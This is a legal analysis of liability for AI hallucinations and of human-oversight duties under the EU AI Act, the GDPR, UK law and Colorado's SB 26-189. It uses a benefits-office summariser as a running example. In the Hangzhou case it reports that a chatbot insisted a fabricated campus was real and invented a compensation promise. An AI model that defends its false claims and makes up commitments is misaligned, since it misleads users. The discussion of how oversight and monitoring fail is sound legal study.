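The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has relied on this article in complaints against OpenAI. The first, filed with the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI declined to correct the date, and said it could block information about him but could not block the birth date without affecting other information. noyb argued that a company that cannot produce accurate data about people should not use its system to produce such data.

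The second, much more serious complaint was filed in Norway in March 2025. A man with no criminal record asked ChatGPT about himself, and the answer said he had been convicted of murdering his own children. It mixed this false claim with true details, including his home town. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. It also argued that a notice about possible mistakes does not make inaccurate data accurate.

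noyb seems right on that last point. The GDPR contains no exception for data with a disclaimer, and a stranger who read the answer might have believed it. It is harder to say what OpenAI can reasonably do. A language model does not store a false birth date in one place where an engineer could change it, so suppression may be the closest available remedy, though it would also remove true information.

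Some data protection authorities emphasise the effort made to reduce false output. Li and colleagues report that the Swedish authority presents the GDPR's accuracy principle as a practical tool against hallucination and links it to measures such as retrieval-augmented generation, confidence thresholds and human review. That interpretation brings the GDPR close to the AI Act's standard of reducing risk as far as feasible.

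The principle is easier to apply in the benefits office, because once the office saves the summary, "she resigned" is a sentence in a file that an official can correct without changing the model. Article 16 of the GDPR gives the applicant a right to that correction, and Article 82 allows her to claim compensation if a breach of the regulation caused her loss. But she first has to learn that the sentence exists, usually by requesting a copy of her data.

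### China's accuracy duty and the invented campus

The AI Act gives injured people little help in court. In a judgment against Google, the Munich regional court LG München I (2026) observed that the Act only lets them complain to a market surveillance authority, in addition to any remedies under other laws. People harmed by hallucinations have therefore sued under general civil law. According to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, a recurring issue in these cases is whether liability depends on eliminating hallucinations or on reasonably mitigating their risks.

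China's 2023 measures appear to require reducing false output, not eliminating it. The April draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text requires only effective measures to improve accuracy, and the Hangzhou Internet Court relied on this wording in December 2025.

A user, Mr Liang, asked a chatbot about university admissions, and its answer described a campus that did not exist, according to Sixth Tone. When he objected, the chatbot again presented the answer as correct. It also generated a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong, and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou court. Mr Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

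The court dismissed the claim. According to CTILS, it held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system has no legal personality and the company had not used the chatbot to express its own intention. It also held that Mr Liang could not reasonably rely on such a promise, because generated text is uncertain.

The court then applied ordinary fault liability instead of strict product liability, under which a producer pays for a defect even if it was careful. It classed the chatbot as a service, partly because generated output lacks stable quality measures that anyone could inspect. It also feared that strict liability would hold back innovation. The court's point about quality measures is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which assumes that providers can choose such measures and publish the results.

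To decide whether the company was at fault, the court considered three duties. Providers have a strict duty to review toxic and illegal content, but they need not guarantee that all other content is correct. They must also tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use industry-standard technical safeguards. The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and it showed that it used several layers of safeguards. The court found that the company was not at fault and that Mr Liang had not shown any actual harm.

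The court gave warnings considerable weight but did not treat them as sufficient. It also said that services in areas such as healthcare and psychological counselling must meet higher technical requirements. Its examples did not include public benefits, so it is unclear how much care the court would expect from the maker of the benefits system.

Another Chinese case ended differently. OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, reports that Baidu's AI falsely said a lawyer had been sentenced to prison. The court held Baidu liable for the damage to his reputation and ordered an apology. In June 2026, MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reported an appeal decision that may belong to the same dispute. The Nanjing court held the provider accountable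 but did not impose strict liability.

These outcomes are compatible. Mr Liang was a user who had seen the warnings and lost nothing. The lawyer suffered harm because other people could read a false statement about him, and a notice to those readers does little to protect his reputation.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The American case also involved a false accusation against a third person, but the provider won. As Cai recounts, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its answer included the false claim that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025, the Superior Court of Gwinnett County gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial.

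The court gave three independent reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had indicated that it could not open the link he supplied, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. Third, he had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

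Walters argued, in effect, that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a system it knew could produce falsehoods. The court replied that this would make even a careful developer liable for any mistake, which amounts to strict liability. Like the Hangzhou court, it required OpenAI to take reasonable care but not to eliminate hallucinations.

Warnings mattered more here than in any of the other cases, but the facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. The only reader was a journalist who had access to the real complaint and did not believe the summary. If an employer had read the same accusation and rejected Walters for a job, the first and third reasons would have been much weaker.

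### The German rulings on AI Overviews

The Munich court took a stricter line in its judgment of 28 May 2026. Two related publishing companies had found that searching for one of their names with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an AI Overview, the summary Google displays with its search results. The overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes. The software had confused the publishers with unrelated businesses. One cited source, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers.

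They complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A largely similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The court granted an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach.

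LG München I treated the overview as Google's own statement. The software had written new sentences in its own structure, and some of the claims did not appear in any of the linked pages. German law does not require fault for an injunction of this kind. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and considers the theory of liability the unusual part of the case.

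Google argued that users could follow the links and knew that they should not trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who makes it. The overview was self-contained and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. A benefits summary could likewise lose much of its value if it is safe only when the caseworker reads the whole file.

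The injunction forbids particular false statements about two companies. It does not require Google to eliminate hallucinations in general, and Google could probably comply by showing no overview for the relevant searches. The court also considered that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint. After a complaint, the provider has to compare the overview with its sources, even if the error is not obvious. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this duty may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement the overview is.

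Google plans to appeal, according to ORF Middle East, and other German judges may not follow the decision. On 1 June, a Berlin regional court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. According to Grünecker, the court reasoned that users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites and that the search company only supplies the technical framework. The two courts applied different laws, so their decisions do not strictly conflict, but they took opposite views of how users understand the text.

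The Munich reasoning is more convincing when the software adds something its sources do not contain. No website operator made the false claim, so if the search company were not responsible either, the publishers would have had nobody to sue. The Berlin view works better for a summary that repeats an error from a website.

The Munich decision is also closer to the Hangzhou and Georgia cases than it first appears, because the publishers asked a court to stop a statement, while Mr Liang and Walters asked for money. A legal system can reasonably order a careful company to remove a falsehood without making it pay for every falsehood it failed to prevent.

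An organisation that offers a chatbot to the public can also be liable for its false output. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German case in which the chatbot on a medical practice's website made misleading claims. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. A benefits office that let applicants ask a chatbot about their entitlements should not expect to avoid responsibility for the answers.

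### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has rejected the Hangzhou court's distinction between a product and an AI service. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

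An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One hallucination does not necessarily make a product defective, since few people can expect a language model never to err, but a medical system that regularly invents doses probably would be.

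The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, and must presume a defect if the provider refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Once the high-risk duties apply, a breach of Article 15 of the AI Act could therefore help an injured person prove a defect. The provider remains liable for defects caused by its own updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

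Warnings count for less under the Directive than they did in Hangzhou or Georgia. According to its recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. In most cases, a provider can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but hallucination is too well known for that defence to be promising.

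It is not entirely clear how the Directive applies to false text. According to its recitals, information such as the content of e-books and media files is not a product. A provider might argue that a false answer is only information, and the injured person would reply that the software malfunctioned in producing it. The injured person's argument seems stronger for a system whose whole purpose is to generate reliable text, but the courts will have to decide.

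The larger limit is that the Directive compensates people only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, excluding property and data used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation. Walters and the Chinese lawyer would have had no claim under it, and neither would the German publishers, since companies cannot claim at all.

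The benefits applicant's claim would also usually fail, because losing six months of payments to a false sentence is a purely financial loss. She would have to appeal the decision or rely on data protection law or national rules on the liability of public authorities. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made some fault-based claims for such losses easier to prove. The new Directive will help her only if the refusal makes her ill and she can trace the illness to the summary.

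## What human oversight of a high-risk system must include

The accuracy rules allow some false sentences, and the AI Act relies on people to limit the resulting harm. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

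Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the benefits office example, the provider could build in a link from each sentence of the summary to its source page, or specify that the caseworker must open the employer's letter before refusing a claim. Providers have a reason to prefer measures that the deployer carries out, since the deployer pays for the staff time.

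### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people overseeing the system must understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. A caseworker would need to know, for instance, that the software reads typed letters well but often misreads handwriting. The provider may not know this itself if it built the product on another company's language model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for the maker of such a tool. They warn that gaps in what the model's developer discloses can make it hard for the deployer to oversee the finished system. The provider can close some of these gaps without the developer's help by testing its own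 product on realistic files.

Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act specifically mentions systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, as both versions of the benefits software do. Read literally, this provision does not require anyone to reduce the bias.

The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. With a risk score, this means knowing what 0.8 means. A summary needs interpretation too, and part of the danger is that it seems not to. "No record of a dismissal" could mean that the software searched the whole file and found nothing, or that it could not read the scanned pages. A link to the source helps the caseworker check. An explanation written by the model is less useful because it can also be hallucinated.

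The overseer must be free, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A caseworker disregards a summary when she reads the file instead. She overrides a recommendation to refuse a claim when she grants it. Reversing a refusal is usually harder, because by then it may have stopped a payment and triggered a debt notice in another computer system.

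Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses two running examples, an insulin pump and a system that grants public aid automatically. Simply switching off the pump could harm the patient. For the aid system, a safe state would presumably be one in which existing payments continue and staff process new claims by hand. If the office has since cut the staff who could do this, stopping the system will leave applicants without money.

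Under Recital 73, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also, where appropriate, build in operational constraints that the system cannot override. One such constraint could prevent the benefits software from stopping a payment.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

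The word "separately" is important. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 4% of them. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and tends to agree, the figure will be much closer to 20%. The rule also blocks more true matches, since two independent reviewers who each reject 10% of them will together block 19%.

EU or national lawmakers can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate. A false match probably does the most harm in these fields, so much of the rule's practical value will depend on how often lawmakers grant this exemption.

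### The deployer's duty to assign capable people

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this the deployer's only explicit oversight obligation, while the Act is more prescriptive about the provider's design. According to the German engineering association VDE, the deployer's related duties under Article 26 include following the instructions for use, keeping input data relevant and representative, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

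For the caseworker, competence means knowing benefits law, and training should cover the software she uses and its usual errors. An office can give her authority on paper but weaken it in practice by requiring a manager's signature when she departs from a recommendation but not when she follows it, because this makes agreeing easier.

Support has to include time. EDPS (2025), a paper on automated decisions in general by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy authority, lists sufficient time for review and fair working conditions among the organisational measures that oversight needs. A caseworker with 40 files to review in a seven-hour day has about ten minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 25 minutes, she can't check every summary, however well trained she is.

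These duties start in December 2027 for the benefits office. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until then, only contracts can determine whether a human fallback is real. An office that buys software now could therefore use the purchase contract to require a working override, a test of the stop function and staff training.

### Approving every output and supervising the system

Requiring a person to approve every output is importantly different from having her supervise the system, although people often describe any human involvement as "human in the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the approver to a gate, because no output gets through without her. A supervisor is more like a switch, because the system runs by default and she can change its course. The caseworker is a gate if the benefits software proposes a payment and waits for her approval,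 and a switch if it pays after 48 hours unless she objects.

The Act generally requires that a human be able to override or stop a high-risk system. Article 14(4) lists the abilities to monitor, interpret, override and stop, but no duty to approve each output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads the article the same way, as requiring that a human be able to override, not that one be present. The biometric rule supports this reading, since there would have been little reason to make human confirmation compulsory for one kind of system if Article 14 already required somebody to approve every output.

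AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, notes that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. Nobody can approve each use of a car's automatic emergency brake, and a spam filter would be useless if someone had to approve its decision on every message. AESIA adds that less human oversight calls for more demanding checks and governance elsewhere.

A human approval step can also fail to provide oversight. Baum and Laux point out that someone who clicks "approve" on everything without judging it is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. They define an overseer as a person who is systematically prepared and well placed to monitor consciously and intervene in order to substantially reduce the risks. On their account, a supervisor who does not handle most cases can protect applicants better than a caseworker who signs every one.

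Some writers define oversight as something outside the ordinary chain of decisions. The Act's wording seems less strict. It applies the automation bias provision in particular to systems that advise human decision-makers, whose review is often a step in that chain. A caseworker who disregards a false summary and reads the file is also doing what Article 14(4)(d) describes.

Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they warn that she will find it hard to stay critical of a process she helps to run. One of their remedies is to add layers of oversight, so that the caseworker checks individual claims while a separate team looks for patterns across the office. This would help with hallucinations, because a caseworker who meets two false resignations in a month may put them down to chance, but a team that sees sixty across the office will suspect the software.

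Other laws, including Article 22 of the GDPR, can still require an office to have people make individual decisions.

### What the draft standard covers

The Act does not explain how to provide any of this, so much will depend on a European standard that is still a draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the English text on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and is not specific to any sector. As recently as December 2025, according to the Spanish guide, a single standard was expected to cover oversight, logging and transparency.

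To speed up their AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if a draft passes the enquiry vote and the formal vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry will go into the next version. If this applies to the oversight standard, critics' comments on the August text may not change the first edition much.

The clause topics discussed here come only from DIN's published table of contents, which lists the draft's headings but not its requirements, so they don't show how strict the draft is. The benefits office examples are guesses at how a provider might apply the draft.

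The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. For retrospective review, a supervisor could compare a sample of last week's summaries with the files. This can improve later summaries, but it helps last week's applicants only if the office delays decisions until the review is finished. With alert-triggered intervention, the software could flag a sentence that it cannot match to any page, and the caseworker would look it up. However, nobody would check a false sentence that triggered no alert. Continuous monitoring, which means watching the system as it runs, suits a power grid better than a benefits office.

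One heading concerns the "reaction timeframe", presumably the time people have to act before an error does harm. They may have only minutes to correct an insulin dose, but a wrongly refused claim may do little damage until the next payment date, so slower review can be adequate. The EDPS still considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential, because the operator can step in before the output takes effect.

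The draft also has a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so its drafters evidently expect some systems to act too fast for people to intervene. People can set limits on such systems beforehand. In an example from Baum and Laux, a driver cannot intervene in emergency braking but may be able to adjust its sensitivity. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents and argues that it is compatible with Article 14. If watching and reacting is not effective enough, the provider would have to design the agent so that people can constrain it in advance.

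*Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14(4) presupposes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents in practice. This concern is justified for hallucinations, because a limit set in advance can stop an agent from cancelling a payment but not from falsely reporting a resignation in a summary it is allowed to write.

Another heading is "overload and conflict". Overload can arise when, for example, the software flags five sentences in each of 60 files and each sentence takes a minute to check. A reviewer will then need five hours a day for the alerts alone and will start dismissing them unread. A provider could reduce the number of alerts by flagging only facts that decide eligibility, but the software would then miss errors in other facts.

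The table of contents also has separate entries for awareness of automation bias and testing for it. The testing entry could matter a great deal, because the Act itself mentions only awareness. Another entry, under the measures that providers leave to deployers, is "limitations on residual risk". This suggests that there are limits on how much risk a provider may pass to the deployer's staff, but the table of contents does not specify them.

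### A bias that providers cannot control

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Their main criticism is that the Act places the duty to address automation bias on the provider, which is the wrong party or at least not the only right one. Research links automation bias to tiredness, personality, training, accountability, workload, task complexity and screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but not how many files an office gives each caseworker or how tired the caseworkers are.

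Yet Article 14(4)(b) requires only the provider to enable awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to display a notice. They argue that a notice would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26(2), since nobody can determine what training and support an overseer needs without considering automation bias. That reading is convincing for training but less so for staffing levels, although an authority could rely on the words "necessary support".

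Despite this criticism, providers are still responsible for what they control. The benefits software could prompt the caseworker to enter the reason the job ended, as given in the employer's letter, before it displays its own summary. This might reduce her reliance on the summary without making her more aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would probably welcome this, because they object that the Act's wording covers only awareness when other measures may also work.

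A badly designed measure could also make people trust the system too little. To protect itself, a provider could add expressions of doubt to every summary, and caseworkers might then reject correct statements. Those errors would harm the office and its applicants. The Act does not mention this excessive distrust, known as algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the omission may reflect a preference for human mistakes over leaving decisions to a machine.

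Article 14 does not apply to exempt systems, such as the summariser. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to consider the Article 14 safeguard when they assess whether their systems are exempt. This seems sensible and should add little work, since providers must document the assessment anyway.

### Can anyone test whether oversight is effective?

The Act requires effective oversight but does not define "effective". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes effective oversight as oversight that reduces the occurrence and severity of harms. A caseworker who has the power to override the software, as described in Article 14(4)(d), but never notices an error would not meet this standard. Much of the dispute over testing is about whether an inspector should look for the ability to intervene or for evidence that intervention prevents harm.

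A checklist can partly show whether a person is able to oversee a system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has received adequate training. An auditor can work through such a list quickly and apply it to many organisations. But an office could satisfy every item while its caseworkers approve the system's outputs without checking them.

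The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while the tester measures how many erroneous outputs they detect and whether they correct them accurately. In the benefits office, that could mean planting false sentences in 100 summaries, mixing them with correct ones, and counting the errors that caseworkers catch and the true statements they wrongly reject. Langer and colleagues consider such tests much better evidence, but expensive and dependent on people who know how to run user studies. The results may not apply to another office, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff.

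An experiment on human oversight needs an agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider treats it as a sign of unfairness if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold. The overseer may still decide, after looking at the candidates, that the selection was fair, and a tester cannot tell from the numbers whether she was right or merely deferred to the machine. Oversight of hallucinations is easier to test because a tester can usually say which sentences a caseworker should have caught. For example, the employer's letter settles whether the applicant resigned.

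Records of real work are cheaper to gather than experimental results, but they are weaker evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention. An approval eight seconds after the caseworker opened a 60-page file would suggest that she had not read it, but a twenty-minute gap would not show that she had, since she may have been on the telephone. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more generally that a log can satisfy part of the duty to keep records without showing that effective oversight was possible, if nobody can tell from it what the overseer saw and how that related to the decision. The benefits software would therefore have to record which documents the caseworker opened and what she changed, as well as when she clicked. A drawback is that such a detailed log would also let managers watch their staff closely.

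Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But automation bias can be common even in an office with a perfect checklist. It would be better to run experiments on the systems that could do the most harm and on a random few of the rest. Providers might object to the expense, but Langer and colleagues also warn that without a testable standard, small companies would not know whether they comply, and almost any arrangement could pass because its owner could justify it afterwards.

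### Article 50(4): when human review removes a duty

Under Article 50(4) of the Act, human review can instead help exempt deployers from a disclosure duty. Deployers must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, whether or not the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* states that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions must be met. There is a separate exception for law enforcement.

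The summary in the applicant's file needs no label, because the European Commission (2026) counts a text as published only if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated readers can access it. If a chatbot drafts an explanation of the new benefit rules for the office's website, that page would count as published, and it probably concerns a matter of public interest. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the draft guidelines defined such matters broadly enough to include public administration. The office can publish the page without a label if an official reviews it and the office takes editorial responsibility.

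This reviewer checks a single text before it is released. She does not have to monitor the chatbot or be able to stop it, and the conditions of the exception do not mention training or automation bias. Article 14 requires oversight, whereas her review exempts someone from a different duty.

The exception has a reasonable basis, since newspaper readers do not expect a label on every article that might contain a mistake, and editorial responsibility gives them somebody to hold to account. But it also encourages cursory review, which could be enough to avoid the label without catching the errors. Greenberg Traurig reports that the draft guidelines interpreted the exception narrowly, which should discourage this. The final guidelines of 20 July are not binding, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out, so the courts may take a different view.

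Editorial responsibility may come too late for benefits applicants. If the page wrongly says that people whose employer has closed cannot claim, some of them will never apply and so will have no decision to appeal.

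## When a decision about a person needs a human

A tool that summarises benefits cases can still contribute to a refusal even if it falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class, and some laws apply to the refusal itself. The duties under these laws depend on how the decision affects the person and how much software contributed to it. Some of the laws give an organisation a reason to involve a human before the decision takes effect, while others let the affected person ask a human to reconsider it afterwards.

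### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, divides the article into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. A refusal of unemployment benefit easily meets the last condition.

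An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, she has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A public benefits office would normally need a law authorising the decision. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, although a recital lists human intervention among them.

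The GDPR doesn't require a human in every decision. An office can involve a human before the decision is made, which takes it outside Article 22, or automate the decision under an exception and provide a human afterwards.

The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid, since a process is not fully automatic if an official signs each refusal. The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated a probability of repayment and that the lender made the decision.

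The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog explains that the Court relied on the referring German court's description of lending practice, in which an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, the applicant could not have used Article 22 rights against SCHUFA, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

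According to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the judgment also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. This matters to benefits applicants, who may not know that software was involved.

If caseworkers in the benefits office accept nearly every recommendation to refuse, an applicant could argue that the recommendation is the decision and that the caseworker's signature is a formality. The analogy with SCHUFA is good but incomplete, because the Court was dealing with two organisations and a gap in legal protection between them, whereas the benefits office runs the software, makes the decision and is responsible for both. Still, if another company's score can count as a decision, it would be strange if an explicit recommendation to refuse could not.

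The judgment fits a summary less well than a score. "She resigned" is not a probability, and the caseworker still has to apply the benefit rules to it. But if the caseworker never opens the file, that sentence may decide the claim just as a low score decides a loan application. The judgment does not settle whether a court would treat a false statement of fact the same way.

### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

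The UK has replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced these articles, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. They cover the same sort of decision, one with legal or similarly significant effects, but define "solely" automated as having no meaningful human involvement, so a person's signature alone should not count as enough involvement.

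The UK restricts automated decisions less than the EU does. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the reform as a move from prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. A UK office can let software refuse a claim with no human involved beforehand, as long as the office tells the applicant about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

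The UK has kept a stricter rule for special category data, which includes health data. An organisation can base a fully automated decision on such data only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Many benefit files contain medical evidence, so this rule could cover much of a benefits office's work.

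*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) sets out the ICO's tests for meaningful involvement. The ICO published it for consultation on 31 March, closed the consultation on 29 May, and still presented the text as a draft in June. It is unclear whether the ICO has since finalised it. Organisations can use the tests as a guide to the regulator's thinking, but the details may change.

According to Inside Privacy, the draft requires human involvement to be active, not tokenistic. The reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because designers finish their work before anyone applies and cannot influence a particular outcome. So a benefits office couldn't count the officials who wrote the model's instructions as its human reviewers.

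The draft also excludes systems that only apply rules a human has set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. This makes sense for payment cards, but read literally, the exclusion would also cover a simple program that checks an applicant's income against a limit, even though the income it uses may be wrong. The AI Act probably excludes such a program too.

The ICO also studied how employers use automated recruitment tools. It worked with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and drew on public opinion research and its earlier audits of companies that supply such tools. Many employers described their tools as decision support, but the ICO found that often no human was meaningfully involved and that the tools were in effect making significant decisions about candidates.

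The employers took part voluntarily, so the study can't show how common the problem is across the economy. It may understate the problem, since volunteers may well be more careful than other employers. Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft impact assessment for the same guidance, infers that true prevalence is low because many systems keep some human involvement. The study casts doubt on that inference, because the survey answers may be wrong if employers mislabel their tools as decision support.

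The assessment also cites a survey of organisations that have adopted AI, in which 84% reported checking automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures describe what organisations believe or want to report, and the recruitment study is a reason to treat them with caution.

### Colorado's SB 26-189

US states are starting to regulate these decisions too. Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the main change as a shift from duties of care and risk assessments to notices and individual rights.

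The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to a "consequential decision", meaning one that affects a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of seven fields: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and public benefits. Decisions about prices and other terms count if they are likely to restrict access substantially. Routine scheduling and advertising do not count, and many health organisations have a separate exemption.

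It is less certain that the Act covers a state benefits office. The Act lists eligibility for public benefits among the decisions, but it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado" and the bill does not define "person". A state agency could argue that it doesn't do business. A private contractor that checks eligibility for the state would have a weaker argument.

The software must also "materially influence" the decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law firm ZwillGen says this is narrower than the 2024 law, which covered output that was merely capable of altering the outcome.

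The recommendation version of the benefits software fits this description, but the summary version probably does not. The Act excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review, and it makes no exception for summaries that are wrong. The applicant wrongly described in a summary as having resigned might therefore have no right to review under the Act, although she would have one if the same software had also recommended refusal.

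She could reply that the software did more than summarise, because it drew a conclusion about her. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) suggests that this argument would be difficult to make. It defines an "other inference" as an opinion, a characterisation or a non-objective conclusion. "She is unreliable" clearly fits that definition, but "She resigned on 3 May" looks like an objective statement, even though it is false.

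### Review on request in Colorado

Colorado does not require a human to take part before the decision. The deployer must give notice that it uses the software, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and to explain the person's rights. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" to the extent "commercially reasonable".

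The Act defines meaningful human review as review by someone with "authority to approve, modify, or override a consequential decision" who also meets four conditions:

- She "considers relevant, available primary evidence".
- She "is trained to conduct the review".
- She "does not default to the system output".
- She "has access to sufficient information to understand" the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input and the main factors behind it.

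Of these requirements, checking primary evidence is the most useful against hallucinations. The reviewer has to read the employer's letter, where she can see that the applicant did not resign. Training and authority help little if she reads only the model's text.

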